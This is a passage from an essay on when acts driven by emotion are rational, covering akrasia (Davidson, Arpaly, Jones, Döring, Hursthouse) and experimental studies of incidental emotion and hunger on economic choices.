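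Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used a stricter test from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Their participants chose among bundles containing different amounts of two goods, and the terms of trade between the goods varied from one set of bundles to the next. If a person chooses bundle *x* at prices *p* when bundle *y* would have cost no more, the choice reveals that *x* is at least as good to them as *y*. Choosing *y* at other prices *q* then violates the axiom if *x* would have been strictly cheaper. The same rule applies when *x* is connected to *y* through a chain of such choices. A finite set of choices satisfies the axiom exactly when all the choices maximise a single utility function that increases in both goods.

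A woman would violate the axiom if she took three chocolate bars from one set when she could have had six juices, and three juices from another when she could have had six chocolate bars. If more is better, the first choice implies that she prefers three chocolate bars to three juices, and the second implies the opposite, so no single ranking fits both. Camille and colleagues found that people with ventromedial damage were more likely to violate the axiom.

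The two experiments seem to show that people with this damage lack a coherent ranking even of everyday goods. In 2022, Linda Yu, Jason Dana and Joseph Kable, who had himself worked on the 2011 study, challenged that reading in *Individuals with Ventromedial Frontal Damage Display Unstable but Transitive Preferences during Decision Making*. Cycles can arise by chance. Suppose someone is nearly indifferent among three things and chooses between each pair as if by tossing a coin. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so this person will look irrational one time in four. If each pair comes up only once, the experimenter cannot tell a person with no ranking from one whose ranking is weak or wavering.

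Yu and her colleagues therefore had people choose repeatedly among works of art, brands of chocolate bar and gambles. They compared people with ventromedial damage, people with other frontal damage and healthy people. Those with ventromedial damage reversed their choices more often. But under tests that allow for this variability, the choices of every person in this group were consistent with transitive preferences, that is, preferences without cycles. The damage seems to make preferences less stable without making them cyclical.

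All three studies support the claim that reliable preferences depend on this region of the brain, but they give much weaker support to the claim that preferences consist partly of emotions. The inconsistency scores measure choices, and they do not show that patients chose erratically because a feeling was missing. The region may also be needed to compare values or to attend to the relevant features of the options, so an injury there could disturb these abilities along with emotion. And if feelings sustain the process of choosing in this region, as Damasio thinks, losing them would unsettle choices even if feelings were only causes of preferences, as the power station is only a cause of the lamp's light.

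Damage there doesn't abolish emotion in general either. Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) had patients with ventromedial damage play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept the division or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than the comparison groups did, which looks more like poorly controlled anger than cold calculation.

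The choices these people made also had little to do with love. Someone may waver between two brands of chocolate but not about whether their daughter should recover from an illness. A direct test of constitution would have to measure patients' emotional responses to their own children and, separately, how they rank outcomes for those children. A patient with no emotional responses but an intact, steady ranking would match the injured mother in the example, and would show that the ranking can exist without the emotions. If the responses and the ranking were always impaired together, constitution could explain it, but so could a causal link between them or their reliance on the same tissue.

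## When an unreflective act from emotion is rational

Even if Russell is right that love is part of what a person wants, an act done from love could still be irrational, especially if the person did not stop to think. Russell says that acts done from love without reflection can be rational, and few people would disagree about the best-known example, a man who dives in to save his drowning wife. It is less clear whether people are rational when they act on a feeling they think they should ignore.

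### The man who saves his wife

The legal philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who can save only one of two people drowning in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Fried wanted to explain how the man could save her without being unfair to the stranger. According to Daniel Callcut, Fried suggested that when impartial considerations favour neither person, the man may let the accident of his marriage decide, because this is no more unfair than a lottery. The stranger's spouse could just as easily have been the one able to help.

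In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1981), Bernard Williams objected that Fried had put the burden of proof in the wrong place by expecting a husband who saves his wife without tossing a coin to justify himself. If the man thinks both that this is his wife and that a man in such a situation may save his wife, Williams said, the second thought is "one thought too many", and his wife might reasonably hope that the first would be enough.

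Williams's view leaves room for thinking about how to help. The man may have to work out whether to swim or throw a rope, and his wife would not mind that, but she would mind if he checked whether he was allowed to save her. If loving someone includes treating her danger as reason enough to help, a husband who needs a further reason loves his wife less than she thought, or in a rather legalistic way.

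Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore's view that when a man's wife is drowning, her danger should seem so important to him that it "drives everything else from his mind". It also quotes Raja Halwani's reply that this "sounds terrible". Halwani is surely right, because if the quickest way to reach her were to push a child out of a lifeboat, we would want the man to consider the child's safety.

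Williams was concerned with a tension between love and morality, so his example doesn't show that the rescue is rational. A loving act can be foolish, for instance if the man can't swim. But most theories of rationality would count the rescue as rational in the ordinary case. It serves what the man wants most, just as the slower crash serves what Russell's cyclist wants. It also agrees with his better judgment, since he would say at once, if asked, that saving her was the best thing to do. A reader makes this point in a comment on *Rational Akrasia* (2009), a post about acting against one's judgment on the blog Philosophy, et cetera. The man may be following his better judgment even though he never considers whether the rescue is permissible.

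So an act can be rational without deliberation, but being spontaneous doesn't make it rational. In *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, Élisabeth Pacherie (2002) describes a well-drilled soldier who clicks his heels on command, although he wants to start a mutiny and would rather not obey. She uses the example to show that many actions don't follow from a conscious intention formed beforehand. She thinks philosophers have neglected emotion because they set out to explain what makes actions rational, and saw emotional acts as typically irrational.

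In another version of the case, the husband's reading in moral philosophy has convinced him that he ought to toss a coin. He is feeling in his pocket for one when he sees his wife go under, and he dives in after her. He does the same thing as before, but now his dive is akratic, because he acts against his own judgment.

### Davidson on weakness of will

R. M. Hare thought that nobody could do this. In his view, sincerely judging that you ought to do something includes telling yourself to do it, and nobody sincerely accepts such a command without obeying it if they can. So either the husband could not help diving, or he never really believed that he ought to toss a coin and meant only that experts on ethics recommend it. Hare's theory allows only the same two explanations when Harriet slaps Alice.

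Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) replies to Hare with an example from J. L. Austin. At a college dinner, the ice cream is divided into one segment per diner, and Austin takes two. He does not lose control of himself or snatch at the dish. He remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse". So akrasia does not require strong emotion, and people who act akratically are often able to stop.

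Donald Davidson set out in 1970 to explain how this is possible. On his definition, a person acts incontinently in doing *b* if they do *b* intentionally, believe that they could do *a* instead, and judge that *a* would be better, all things considered. Davidson also accepted two principles:

1. If a person wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes they are free to do either, they will intentionally do *a* if they intentionally do either.
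2. If a person judges that *a* would be better than *b*, they want to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these principles seem to rule out incontinence. If the husband judges that tossing a coin would be better, he wants to toss it more than he wants to dive, and so he will toss it. Davidson's solution is that a judgment made "all things considered" is conditional, because it ranks the options in light of the reasons the person has considered. The second principle concerns an unconditional judgment that one option is simply better. A person can make the first judgment without the second, just as someone can admit that all the evidence points to rain and still not believe that it will rain. The husband judges that the coin is better in light of everything he has considered, but he also judges, unconditionally, that diving is better.

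Davidson thought that such acts are possible but always irrational. He held that a rational person does what they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. The husband's reason for diving is that his wife is drowning. But he had already counted that reason when he decided in favour of the coin, and he has no further reason to act on it against that decision.

Most readers will think that the husband was right to dive and that his mistake was his theory about the coin. Davidson can agree. Karen Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, points out that a person's considered judgment can be "quite literally" crazy, so it is hard to maintain that obeying it is always more rational than disobeying it. The more plausible claim is only that weakness of will always adds some irrationality to whatever was wrong with the judgment. On that view,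 the husband made two mistakes and was lucky that the second kept him from acting on the first.

### Huckleberry Finn and Emily

Jonathan Bennett discussed a similar case in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. He starts to feel guilty, because he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he decides to turn Jim in. When two men hunting for runaway slaves give him the chance, he finds himself lying to protect Jim. Afterwards he despises himself for lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

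Bennett compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who urged SS officers to overcome any pity they felt for their victims. Himmler had the strength of will that Huck thought he lacked. Nobody thinks Huck should have been more like Himmler, so strength of will is not much of a virtue in someone with appalling principles.

Huck did the right thing, but he may have done so by accident. To find out whether his sympathy was responding to a good reason, we have to ask what he would have done in other circumstances. Suppose he would have lied for anyone who had been pleasant company on a raft, including a murderer who planned to kill again. His lie would then have had little to do with the reason for protecting Jim, which is that Jim is a human being with a right to be free. But if he protected Jim because he had come to know him as a person much like himself, his sympathy was responding to that reason,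 even though his principles left it out.

In Nomy Arpaly's example, published in 2000, the stakes are lower and the person's own welfare is the issue. Emily has always believed she should take a doctorate in chemistry, but once she starts, she feels "restless, sad, and ill-motivated". She feels this way because the programme does not suit her talents, preferences or character, but she does not know that. She regards the feelings as groundless and still believes she should stay. She leaves anyway, and thinks she is being irrational. Later, when she understands why she felt as she did, she gives this poor fit as her reason for leaving, and thinks her irrationality lay in believing for so long that the programme was right for her.

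Arpaly's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. How rational an act is depends on how well it fits all of a person's beliefs and desires, including those they don't have in mind when they deliberate.
2. A better judgment is only one of these beliefs, and it may be wrong about what the others support.
3. Feelings can respond to evidence and desires that the judgment has overlooked.
4. In such a case, acting on the feelings conflicts with one mistaken belief, while obeying the judgment would conflict with a great deal more.
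5. So a person is sometimes more rational in acting against their better judgment than they would be in following it.

People tend to resist the second premise. In the comments on *Rational Akrasia*, the same reader objects that if you think option A has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it is rational to choose A even if you turn out to be wrong. That is true, but Arpaly has in mind a mistake about what one's own evidence and desires support, not about how the world will turn out. An example is a punter whose notes all favour one horse but who concludes that they favour another. *Philosophy, et cetera* gives the example of a new mother who, in a bout of depression, judges that her baby will ruin her life and that the rational thing is to abandon it. She is in fact deeply attached to the child, as her friends can see, and she can't bring herself to leave. Her friends would be relieved that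 her common sense had won, and few would call her irrational.

Arpaly writes that in some cases "following her best judgment would make the agent significantly irrational", while acting against it would make her "only trivially so". Emily would have been more rational still if she had changed her mind about chemistry first and then left. Arpaly asks whether she is advising people to defy their judgments and answers "I do not", in a passage quoted in the blog post *acting rationally* (2019). Such advice would be strange, because anyone who took it would be following a new judgment about what to do. Arpaly distinguishes an account of what makes acts rational from an instruction manual for people who want to be rational, and she offers only the account.

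A defender of Davidson can reply that Emily's procedure was defective even if things turned out well. A pharmacist who calculates a dose, ignores the answer and dispenses the amount that feels right has done something wrong, even if the calculation contained an error and the patient recovers. Emily likewise reached a conclusion about what to do and then did something else.

This reply shows that something was wrong with the combination of Emily's judgment and her act, but not that the act was at fault, because she could have removed the conflict by giving up either one. If her evidence already favoured leaving, she should have given up the judgment. But the reply does raise a real difficulty, because many doctoral students feel restless, sad and ill-motivated in programmes that suit them. When Emily left, she could not tell whether her feelings were a response to good reasons or to a bad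 month, and Arpaly's account doesn't require that she could.

### Tracking reasons and responding to them

Jones agrees with Arpaly that acting against one's better judgment is not always irrational, but thinks that Arpaly's explanation leaves out what makes people agents. Jones's essay begins with a naturalist view of rationality, on which a rule of reasoning has authority only if it helps creatures like us achieve our goals. The main goal in forming beliefs is truth. The philosopher Louise Antony argues that a rule against all bias would defeat this goal, since without some biases people could not learn a language or produce a good scientific theory. Jones thinks the goal in deciding what to do is to act on the reasons we really have. She infers this goal from what people regret about their decisions. Whether obeying one's better judgment helps to achieve it is then an empirical question.

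Some evidence suggests that emotions can respond to reasons that a person's beliefs miss. Jones cites Joseph LeDoux's report of a woman with brain damage who could not recognise her doctors from one meeting to the next. After a doctor pricked her with a tack hidden in his palm, she learned not to shake his hand, although she could not have known why. More complex emotions can also conflict with a person's beliefs. A woman who has learned to regard her subordinate position as proper may still resent it, and her resentment may lead her to question that belief.

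If this account were complete, a reliable emotional mechanism would be enough to make an act rational, and a person's better judgment would have no more authority than any other belief. Jones finds that worrying. A thermostat also registers changes and reacts to them. People who saw themselves as only a set of such mechanisms would no longer see themselves as guiding what they do.

She therefore distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *reason-tracker* registers reasons and behaves accordingly, but it need not have the concept of a reason or any conception of itself. Many animals are reason-trackers. A *reason-responder* guides its actions by reasons that it understands as reasons, which is to say, as justifying one course of action over another. This takes several further abilities:

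- A reason-responder can step back from an impulse. A tennis player who wants to smash a racket into an opponent's face can ask whether there is anything to be said for doing so, or whether this is a desire to get rid of.
- A reason-responder can tell when a reason is *defeated*, so that it no longer counts at all. That something looks green is normally a reason to believe that it is green, but not after an experimenter has said that your contact lenses make everything look green.
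- A reason-responder can tell when a reason is merely *outweighed*. An evening out would be fun, which still counts in its favour even if a deadline matters more.

Jones thinks that reason-responders are also better at tracking reasons, because they can notice when their usual ways of doing so have stopped working.

Jones uses the example of a security guard who acts on feelings of suspicion to show that tracking alone is not enough. The guard's feelings are an excellent guide to who is up to no good, but she has evidence that they are unreliable. Jones thinks it would be irresponsible for the guard to keep following them, given what she has reason to believe. Jones therefore rejects the simple view's conclusion that the guard is rational to do so because the mechanism works.

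Many philosophers conclude that a rational agent must always act on their better judgment. On this *intellectualist* view, the guard may act on a hunch only if she has thought about her record and adopted a policy of trusting her hunches. Jones thinks this is too narrow, and compares it to supposing that people can express concern for others only in words. She thinks people show that they are reason-responders by continually checking and training all the ways they find out what to do, including their emotions and their reasoning. Even a better judgment has authority only if it comes from someone who does this.

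On Jones's view, the guard does not need a policy, as long as she *would* stop relying on her suspicion if it became reasonable for her to believe that it was unreliable. Jones calls this guidance "virtual" because the guard may never have to use it. A parent supervises children playing in the next room in much the same way, if a scream or a long silence would bring the parent in.

This gives Jones a test for when acting against one's better judgment is rational. Both of the following must be true:

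1. The act comes from a mechanism, such as an emotional disposition, that tracks reasons *because* the person has been responding to reasons, whether by training it or by standing ready to correct it.
2. The person would have distrusted their better judgment if their capacity to monitor themselves had been working as it should.

In Jones's example, a woman decides not to raise a certain topic at a meeting, then gets angry and raises it. Afterwards she realises that she had decided to keep quiet out of cowardice, and had not soberly assessed whether this was the issue to risk her credibility on. If her feminist anger is generally a good guide to such matters, and she would have stopped trusting it if it were not, then her outburst was rational, unlike her decision to keep quiet. Jones says that most acts against one's own better judgment are irrational, and she does not think the person can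 easily tell at the time whether theirs is an exception.

Jones's test improves on Arpaly's account because it requires more than a feeling that happens to be right. Whether Emily passes depends on details that the story leaves out. She must have learned over the years to notice when work does not suit her, and she must be someone who would have ignored her restlessness had it usually come to nothing and who, when thinking more clearly, would have become suspicious of a plan she had never questioned. Huck has more trouble with the test, since he has never examined his sympathies, and when he does reflect, he sides with the slave owner. Most of us would still rather say that he acted well for a good reason.

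The second condition is also vague. If a person's self-monitoring works "as it should" whenever it would expose a bad judgment, any sufficiently bad judgment meets the condition, and the test only restates that the judgment was bad. The condition is more informative if it refers to standards the person already has. The woman at the meeting could have recognised cowardice if she had looked for it. Huck's standards would not have helped him, because they were the source of his bad judgment.

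### Emotions as perceptions

Jones explains when we may rely on an emotion, but not how an emotion could support an act. In *Seeing What to Do*, Sabine Döring (2007) argues that emotions support acts much as perceptions support beliefs, and she calls emotions affective perceptions. When you see a cat on the mat, it seems to you that there is a cat on the mat, and when you are indignant, it seems to you that something is unjust. In both cases, you may be right or wrong.

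In Döring's example, someone sees an adult punish a toddler harshly for accidentally dropping an ice cream, becomes indignant and intervenes. According to Döring, in feeling indignant, the onlooker sees the punishment as unjust, and so as something that ought not to have happened. She takes this appearance at face value and judges that the punishment is unjust. She does not infer the injustice from anything else, just as people who see a cat do not infer that it is there. If she also believes that she can do something about the injustice and that it is her responsibility to do so, she can conclude that she ought to intervene. Because her reasoning begins with an emotion, it also moves her to act, whereas a purely intellectual conclusion might not.

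Emotions often persist even when they conflict with a person's judgment, which seems to count against treating them as a source of reasons. Philosophers call such emotions *recalcitrant*. Döring discusses Catherine Elgin's example of Fiona, who knows from careful study that frogs are harmless but still fears them. Fiona may have a phobia, but Hume describes a situation that would frighten almost anyone. A man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage trembles even though he knows the cage will hold him. If fear were a belief that one is in danger, this man would believe both that he is in danger and that he is safe.

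Döring thinks such cases support her theory. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal in length, even after you have measured them. You can see the lines as unequal while believing they are equal without contradicting yourself, because seeing something is different from believing it. Likewise, the man in the cage feels that he is in danger without believing it, so he does not contradict himself either.

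Helm objects to this comparison. Someone who knows about the illusion dismisses the appearance and feels no conflict, whereas Fiona is at odds with herself. Döring answers that we ordinarily trust both our senses and our emotions as sources of information about the world. When either disagrees with our beliefs, two systems we trust are in conflict, even though they don't contradict each other.

Her answer explains the conflict, but not why we criticise Fiona. Nobody thinks less of a person who sees the lines as unequal, however often they have measured them. But we do think there is something unreasonable about fearing frogs one knows to be harmless, and that Fiona might try to get over it. One explanation is that people can gradually train their emotions, as Jones says, but can do very little about the illusion. Another is that Fiona's fear still makes her avoid ponds, while the illusion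 doesn't make anyone do anything. Either way, emotions are more like habits of judgment than the analogy with eyesight suggests.

The theory is also limited in how it handles Emily and Huck. Döring holds that, from the person's own point of view, an emotion makes an act rational only through a judgment that endorses it. The onlooker at the ice cream stall makes that judgment, but Emily thinks her feelings are groundless and Huck thinks his are a weakness. Döring can say that their acts were rational from an outsider's point of view, and that it is useful for emotions to partly escape our control, because their conflicts with judgment can teach us something. But she can't say that Emily's restlessness gave Emily a reason she could recognise when she left.

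Mary Carman (2017), in *Emotionally guiding our actions*, tries to explain how people can guide their actions by emotional considerations that they see as reasons. Like Helm, she connects emotions with caring. She argues that someone who acts from emotion cares, and can therefore be aware of what the emotion is responding to as a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. The person can even be aware of it as the reason for which they should act.

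Suppose Daniel sees Ruth slip on the ice and runs to help her. Because he cares about her, her fall strikes him as a reason to run, without his first judging that it is bad and working out what follows. This seems a good description of the man who saves his wife, and it explains how he can respond to a reason as a reason without one thought too many. It does not obviously apply to Emily, who cares about her own life but doesn't see her restlessness as a sign of anything.

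### Why a fitting emotion can prompt a bad act

The onlooker's indignation is fitting because the punishment really was unjust. It would be fitting even if it were useless or unpleasant. Amusement at a cruel joke may be fitting because the joke is funny, even if it would be kinder not to laugh. An emotion can also be fitting in kind but not in strength, so Harriet may be right to be annoyed about undone homework but wrong to be furious.

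Döring's account helps explain why a fitting emotion does not guarantee a good act. She says that emotions involve a sense of how things ought to *be*, which differs from a conclusion about what one ought to *do*. A grieving person feels that the death ought not to have happened, but cannot undo it. To get from "this ought not to have happened" to "I ought to do that", a person needs further premises about what would help and whose place it is to act. Harriet may be right, in her anger, to see Alice's refusal as defiance, but it does not follow that a slap would make Alice less defiant, or that hitting a ten-year-old is acceptable.

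In *How Emotions Grasp Value*, Antti Kauppinen (2024) connects emotion with action more closely. He rejects the comparison with perception and argues that an emotional experience *directs* a person to act in a characteristic way for a characteristic end. Fear of a loose gorilla directs you to leave quickly to protect yourself, though you need not do so. Kauppinen takes the idea from the Stoics, who held that even a sage will turn pale at a sudden crash but will not assent to the impression that there is something to fear. On this theory, an emotion is fitting if and only if the person has a "presumptively decisive reason" to act as it directs.

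On this definition, Harriet's anger can be fitting without giving her a presumptively decisive reason to slap Alice, because the directive in an emotion is usually general. If anger directs her to stand up to a wrong, she can do that by sending Alice to her room or telling her that she has gone too far. Other considerations can also overrule the directive, since the reason is only presumptively decisive. If anger does direct people specifically to hurt whoever has wronged them, Kauppinen's definition makes it fitting much less often than most people suppose.

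Emotions also narrow what a person takes into account. Andrea Scarantino and Michael Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015) describes three ways this happens. Some emotions don't respond to what the person believes, as when someone with a phobia backs away from a picture of a snake. Emotions also create urgency, so people spend less time finding out what will happen if they act. A man who slaps someone in a bar may not have noticed how much bigger the other man is. And emotions affect how people pay attention, remember and assess risks. The anger of the man in the bar may be fitting and alert him to a real insult, but he learns very little from it about how a fight would go.

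Conversely, an unfitting emotion can prompt a good act. Someone who runs out of a house because they fear a harmless spider, and so escapes a fire they had not noticed, has done what they had most reason to do. But they were lucky rather than rational, because their fear was not a response to the fire.

### Acts with no further end

The acts discussed so far all had some point, even if the person could not have said what it was. Rosalind Hursthouse argued in 1991 that many emotional acts have none. Her examples include rumpling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door out of anger, jumping up and down for joy, covering one's face in the dark out of shame, and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. In the best-known example, Jane, who hates Joan, scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her. Jane does this intentionally, but she need not think it will hurt Joan, relieve her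 own feelings or achieve anything else.

Hursthouse calls an act *arational* if it is intentional, the person does not do it for a reason, and they would not do it if they were not in the grip of an emotion. By "a reason" she means a desire for some end together with a belief that the act is a way to achieve it. On the usual model, called Humean, every intentional action has a reason of this kind. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe that flipping it will produce light. If Hursthouse is right that some intentional acts are arational, this model is false. An arational act is not irrational either, since the person hasn't chosen a bad means to an end.

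Michael Smith defends the Humean model, which explains an action by a desire and a belief. On his account, Jane wanted to scratch out the eyes in the photograph and believed she could do so by doing just what she was doing. Smith admits that this explanation is not very illuminating, and that we also need to know Jane hated Joan to understand why she had such a desire. But he thinks the desire and belief explain why the scratching was an action and not a mere twitch.

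Döring (2003) sides with Hursthouse. Sometimes an emotion gives a person a goal, as fear of a danger gives them the goal of avoiding it. At other times it presents the world as bad in a way the person can't change, and then the feeling itself moves them to act. For example, grief can make a widower roll in his wife's clothes although nothing will bring her back.

Scarantino and Nielsen reject both explanations. They object to Döring's that many feelings, such as the feeling of air from a ceiling fan in one's hair, do not move anyone to act. Döring does not explain what makes emotional feelings different. Their counterexample to Smith is a second widower, who feels no grief and rolls in his dead wife's clothes because of a fetish. Smith would attribute the same desire and belief to both men, so these can't be what makes the grieving man's act emotional. They also describe a father who shoots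 a dog that has attacked his daughter and keeps shooting long after it is dead, when a man who simply wanted to kill it would have stopped.

Smith could answer the example of the two widowers by saying that the desire and belief in his account explain only why each man's movements are actions, and that grief explains the rest. The father's case is harder for Smith, because saying that the father has a new desire to go on shooting only redescribes what we wanted to understand.

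Scarantino and Nielsen explain such acts by treating emotions as tendencies to act that take priority over a person's other plans. Each emotion has its own goal. The goal of fear is to avoid something that seems dangerous, and the goal of anger is to remove an obstacle that seems blameworthy. Some of Hursthouse's acts serve the emotion's goal. Rumpling someone's hair, for example, serves love's goal of being close to them. Other acts are *displaced*, because something blocks the goal and the person does something else. Jane scratches the photograph because she can't bring herself to scratch out Joan's eyes. Animals do similar things. A lioness whose cub has bitten her may attack a tree trunk, and a male stickleback (a small fish) that meets a rival at the edge of its territory, and is ready both to attack and to flee, may start digging.

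This account distinguishes the goal of an emotion from the goals of the person who has it. Hursthouse does not count a slap as arational, because a person who slaps someone in anger usually wants to punish them and believes that slapping will do it. Scarantino and Nielsen also treat striking someone in anger as a direct means to the goal of anger. So Harriet's slap may be a perfectly efficient way to achieve the goal of her anger. If the slap is irrational given her own goals, that is because the goal of her anger isn't what she most wants.

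It also follows that an act is not irrational merely because it has no further end. If Jane has other photographs of Joan, or never wants to see one again, she loses nothing by scratching this one. But if the photograph is also her only picture of her late father, she has sacrificed something she cares about, and she can no longer say that reasons are irrelevant to what she did.

### Conditions for a rational act from emotion

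These arguments suggest five conditions that might make an unreflective act from emotion rational. They give different results for the ordinary rescue (without the coin), for Emily and for Harriet's slap.

| Condition | The rescue | Emily leaves | The slap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act serves the person's ends better than the alternatives | Yes, if he can swim | Yes | No |
| The act agrees with the person's better judgment | Yes | No | No |
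| The emotion is fitting | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| The emotion tracks reasons, and the person would stop trusting it given good evidence against it | Yes, in most marriages | Depends on her history | No |
| The person sees what the emotion responds to as a reason for the act | Yes | No | Perhaps, for a moment |

The condition about ends gives the answers most people would expect, but acts that succeed by luck also meet it. If Emily had left because a fortune-teller frightened her, she would have served her ends equally well.

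Agreement with better judgment can't distinguish Emily from Harriet, because both act against their better judgment. That test would also count the slap as rational if Harriet believed in slapping. Requiring the emotion to be fitting doesn't exclude the slap either, because Alice may really have been defiant. And requiring people to see what moves them as a reason excludes Emily but may include Harriet, who in her anger may feel for a second or two that Alice's defiance fully justifies a slap.

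The best answer seems to combine the conditions about ends and tracking. An unreflective act from emotion is rational if it serves the person's ends because the emotion is responding to what matters in the situation, and if the person would stop relying on the emotion given good evidence that it was misleading. This answer drops Jones's requirement that the person would have distrusted their better judgment, so Huck can satisfy it more easily, provided that his sympathy was a response to Jim as a person. It is also compatible with Davidson's complaint, since Emily would have been more rational if her judgment had agreed with her act.

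The rescue easily meets this combined condition. Emily meets it if her restlessness came from her poor fit with the programme, so that it would have lifted in work that suited her, and if she would have discounted the feeling had she known that she was restless everywhere. Harriet does not meet it. Her anger responded to Alice's defiance but not to the pain and fright that a slap would cause, which matter much more to her. If she has lost her temper before, she also has the kind of evidence that should have made the security guard stop trusting her suspicions. But if Alice had run towards a busy road and Harriet, just as angry and quick, had seized her arm hard enough to hurt, that act would have been rational, because her anger would have been responding to what mattered most.

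## What experiments show about choices made under strong emotion

So far, Harriet's anger has been about Alice. Suppose instead that Harriet's manager humiliates her at work, and that evening she shouts at Alice for leaving a coat on the floor. Harriet would normally have picked it up without a word. Psychologists call an emotion *incidental* to a choice if it comes from something unrelated, as Harriet's anger does, and *integral* if it is about the choice or its likely results. When an incidental emotion changes a choice, they say it has carried over.

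Carry-over is one of three ways emotion may lead people to choose something other than what they want. Second, strong states such as rage and hunger narrow attention, and people in one state are bad at predicting what they will want in another. Third, people who act on an emotion may be wrong about how they will feel afterward.

### Emotion from an unrelated event

Carry-over is fairly easy to study because experimenters can cause an emotion in people chosen at random. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein showed film clips to 199 people, most of them students at Carnegie Mellon University. A sad clip showed the death of a boy's mentor, a disgusting one showed a man using a filthy toilet, and a neutral one showed fish at the Great Barrier Reef. The participants then began what they thought was a separate study, about the price of a set of highlighter pens.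 Half of them already had the pens and could sell them back, while the rest could choose either the pens or cash. Each person made 28 choices between the pens and sums from $0.50 to $14.00, and the experimenters carried out one choice at random so that people had a reason to answer honestly.

After the film about fish, owners wanted an average of $4.80 for the pens, but people without pens valued them at only $3.70. This gap is an example of the endowment effect, the tendency to put a higher price on a thing because one owns it. Disgust lowered both prices and eliminated the gap. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price, so that sad people without pens valued them more than sad owners did. Lerner and colleagues had predicted these results, reasoning that disgust makes people want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new, while sadness makes them want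 to change their circumstances, which they can do by selling or acquiring.

Martinez, Zeelenberg and Rijsman (2011), in *Regret, disappointment and the endowment effect*, found that writing about regret or disappointment changed the prices at which 192 students were willing to trade mugs. After students wrote about a typical day, the average asking price was €3.34 and the average offer was €1.44. After they wrote about something they regretted, the averages were €2.19 and €2.09, and after they wrote about a disappointment, €1.73 and €2.32. Martinez and colleagues say that, rationally, these emotions should have had no effect, because they had nothing to do with the value of a mug.

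The disgusted and regretful people put about the same price on a thing whether or not they owned it, so by one common standard, consistency, they look more rational than the calm ones. A better explanation than improved judgment is that one distortion happened to cancel another. Consistent choices are therefore not enough to show that an emotion did not affect them.

It is less obvious that the sad people made a mistake. If getting something new cheers people up, a set of pens may be worth more to someone who is sad. In *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018) showed 111 students either a sad film clip or a neutral one, then asked them to choose between a water bottle and various amounts of cash. Some of the students had buttered popcorn and a drink while they watched. If sad people want the bottle as a comfort, another comfort should make them want it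 less. The sad students valued the bottle at $6.42, against $5.35 for the others, but the popcorn made no detectable difference. Popcorn may have been the wrong sort of comfort, so this does not fully answer the objection.

The same experiment replicated the original finding that sad people will pay more to get something. The evidence is still thin. Lerner took part in both studies, and the replication did not cover disgust or selling. Garg and colleagues pooled the two results and estimated the effect at 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.77, so the effect could be anything from very small to quite large.

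Replications with other sorts of choices have often failed. Laboratory results on emotion and risk varied enough to prompt a meta-analysis, *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023). A much larger experiment, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), then tested 7,000 people online, with the analysis planned in advance. Film clips strongly changed participants' emotions but had no detectable effect on the risks they took with real money. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, repeated three earlier studies with 1,239 participants and found that disgust did not make people behave less ethically. Gotsman, Noussair and Qu, in *Emotions and market activity*, induced emotions with virtual-reality videos and found no effect on prices in an experimental market, although market events did affect traders' emotions.

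Other researchers do find that emotion carries over into unrelated choices. Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term fluctuations in incidental happiness and economic decision-making*, had people watch an American football game in a sports bar and make decisions during the commercial breaks. Events in the game changed how happy people were, which changed their choices about giving to charity, buying a product, taking risks and trusting others. Perhaps the study found an effect because a game that people care about affects them more than four minutes of film.

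Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, tested whether emotion from one event affects a later choice, using 186 students at the University of Nottingham. Some watched a frightening scene from *The Shining*, others watched real news reports about mad cow disease, and a control group watched fish. They then put a price on a lottery ticket for £12. Both the frightening scene and the news reports changed the prices men gave, the news more strongly, but neither affected women's prices. People who reported more fear did not price the tickets differently from those who reported less. So when an emotional event changes a later choice, the emotion the experimenter meant to produce may not be the cause.

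Carry-over seems to occur in some settings, but less reliably than the early studies suggested. Harriet's bad day is one plausible explanation of the shouting, but an observer would still need to know whether her bad days usually end in shouting.

### Hunger now and hunger next week

George Loewenstein, an economist who helped run the highlighter study, had earlier proposed a more general theory in *Out of Control* (1996). He called hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, drug cravings and strong emotions "visceral factors". These states are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, and they also change how much a person wants other things. As they grow stronger, people focus more narrowly on relieving them, on the present and on themselves. At the extreme, people knowingly act against their own interests. On this theory, Harriet may know when she slaps Alice that she will be sorry in a minute,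 but she gives that regret little weight.

Loewenstein also argued that calm people underestimate how much such states will affect them and forget how much they did in the past. His essay mostly reviews existing findings. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen tested a related prediction in *Predicting Hunger* (1998). They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to be delivered a week later. It would arrive either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they would probably be hungry. The options included fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars. Some workers chose when they were hungry and others when they had just eaten. The table gives the percentage in each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

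| When choosing | Will be hungry next week | Will have just eaten next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Just eaten | 56% | 26% |

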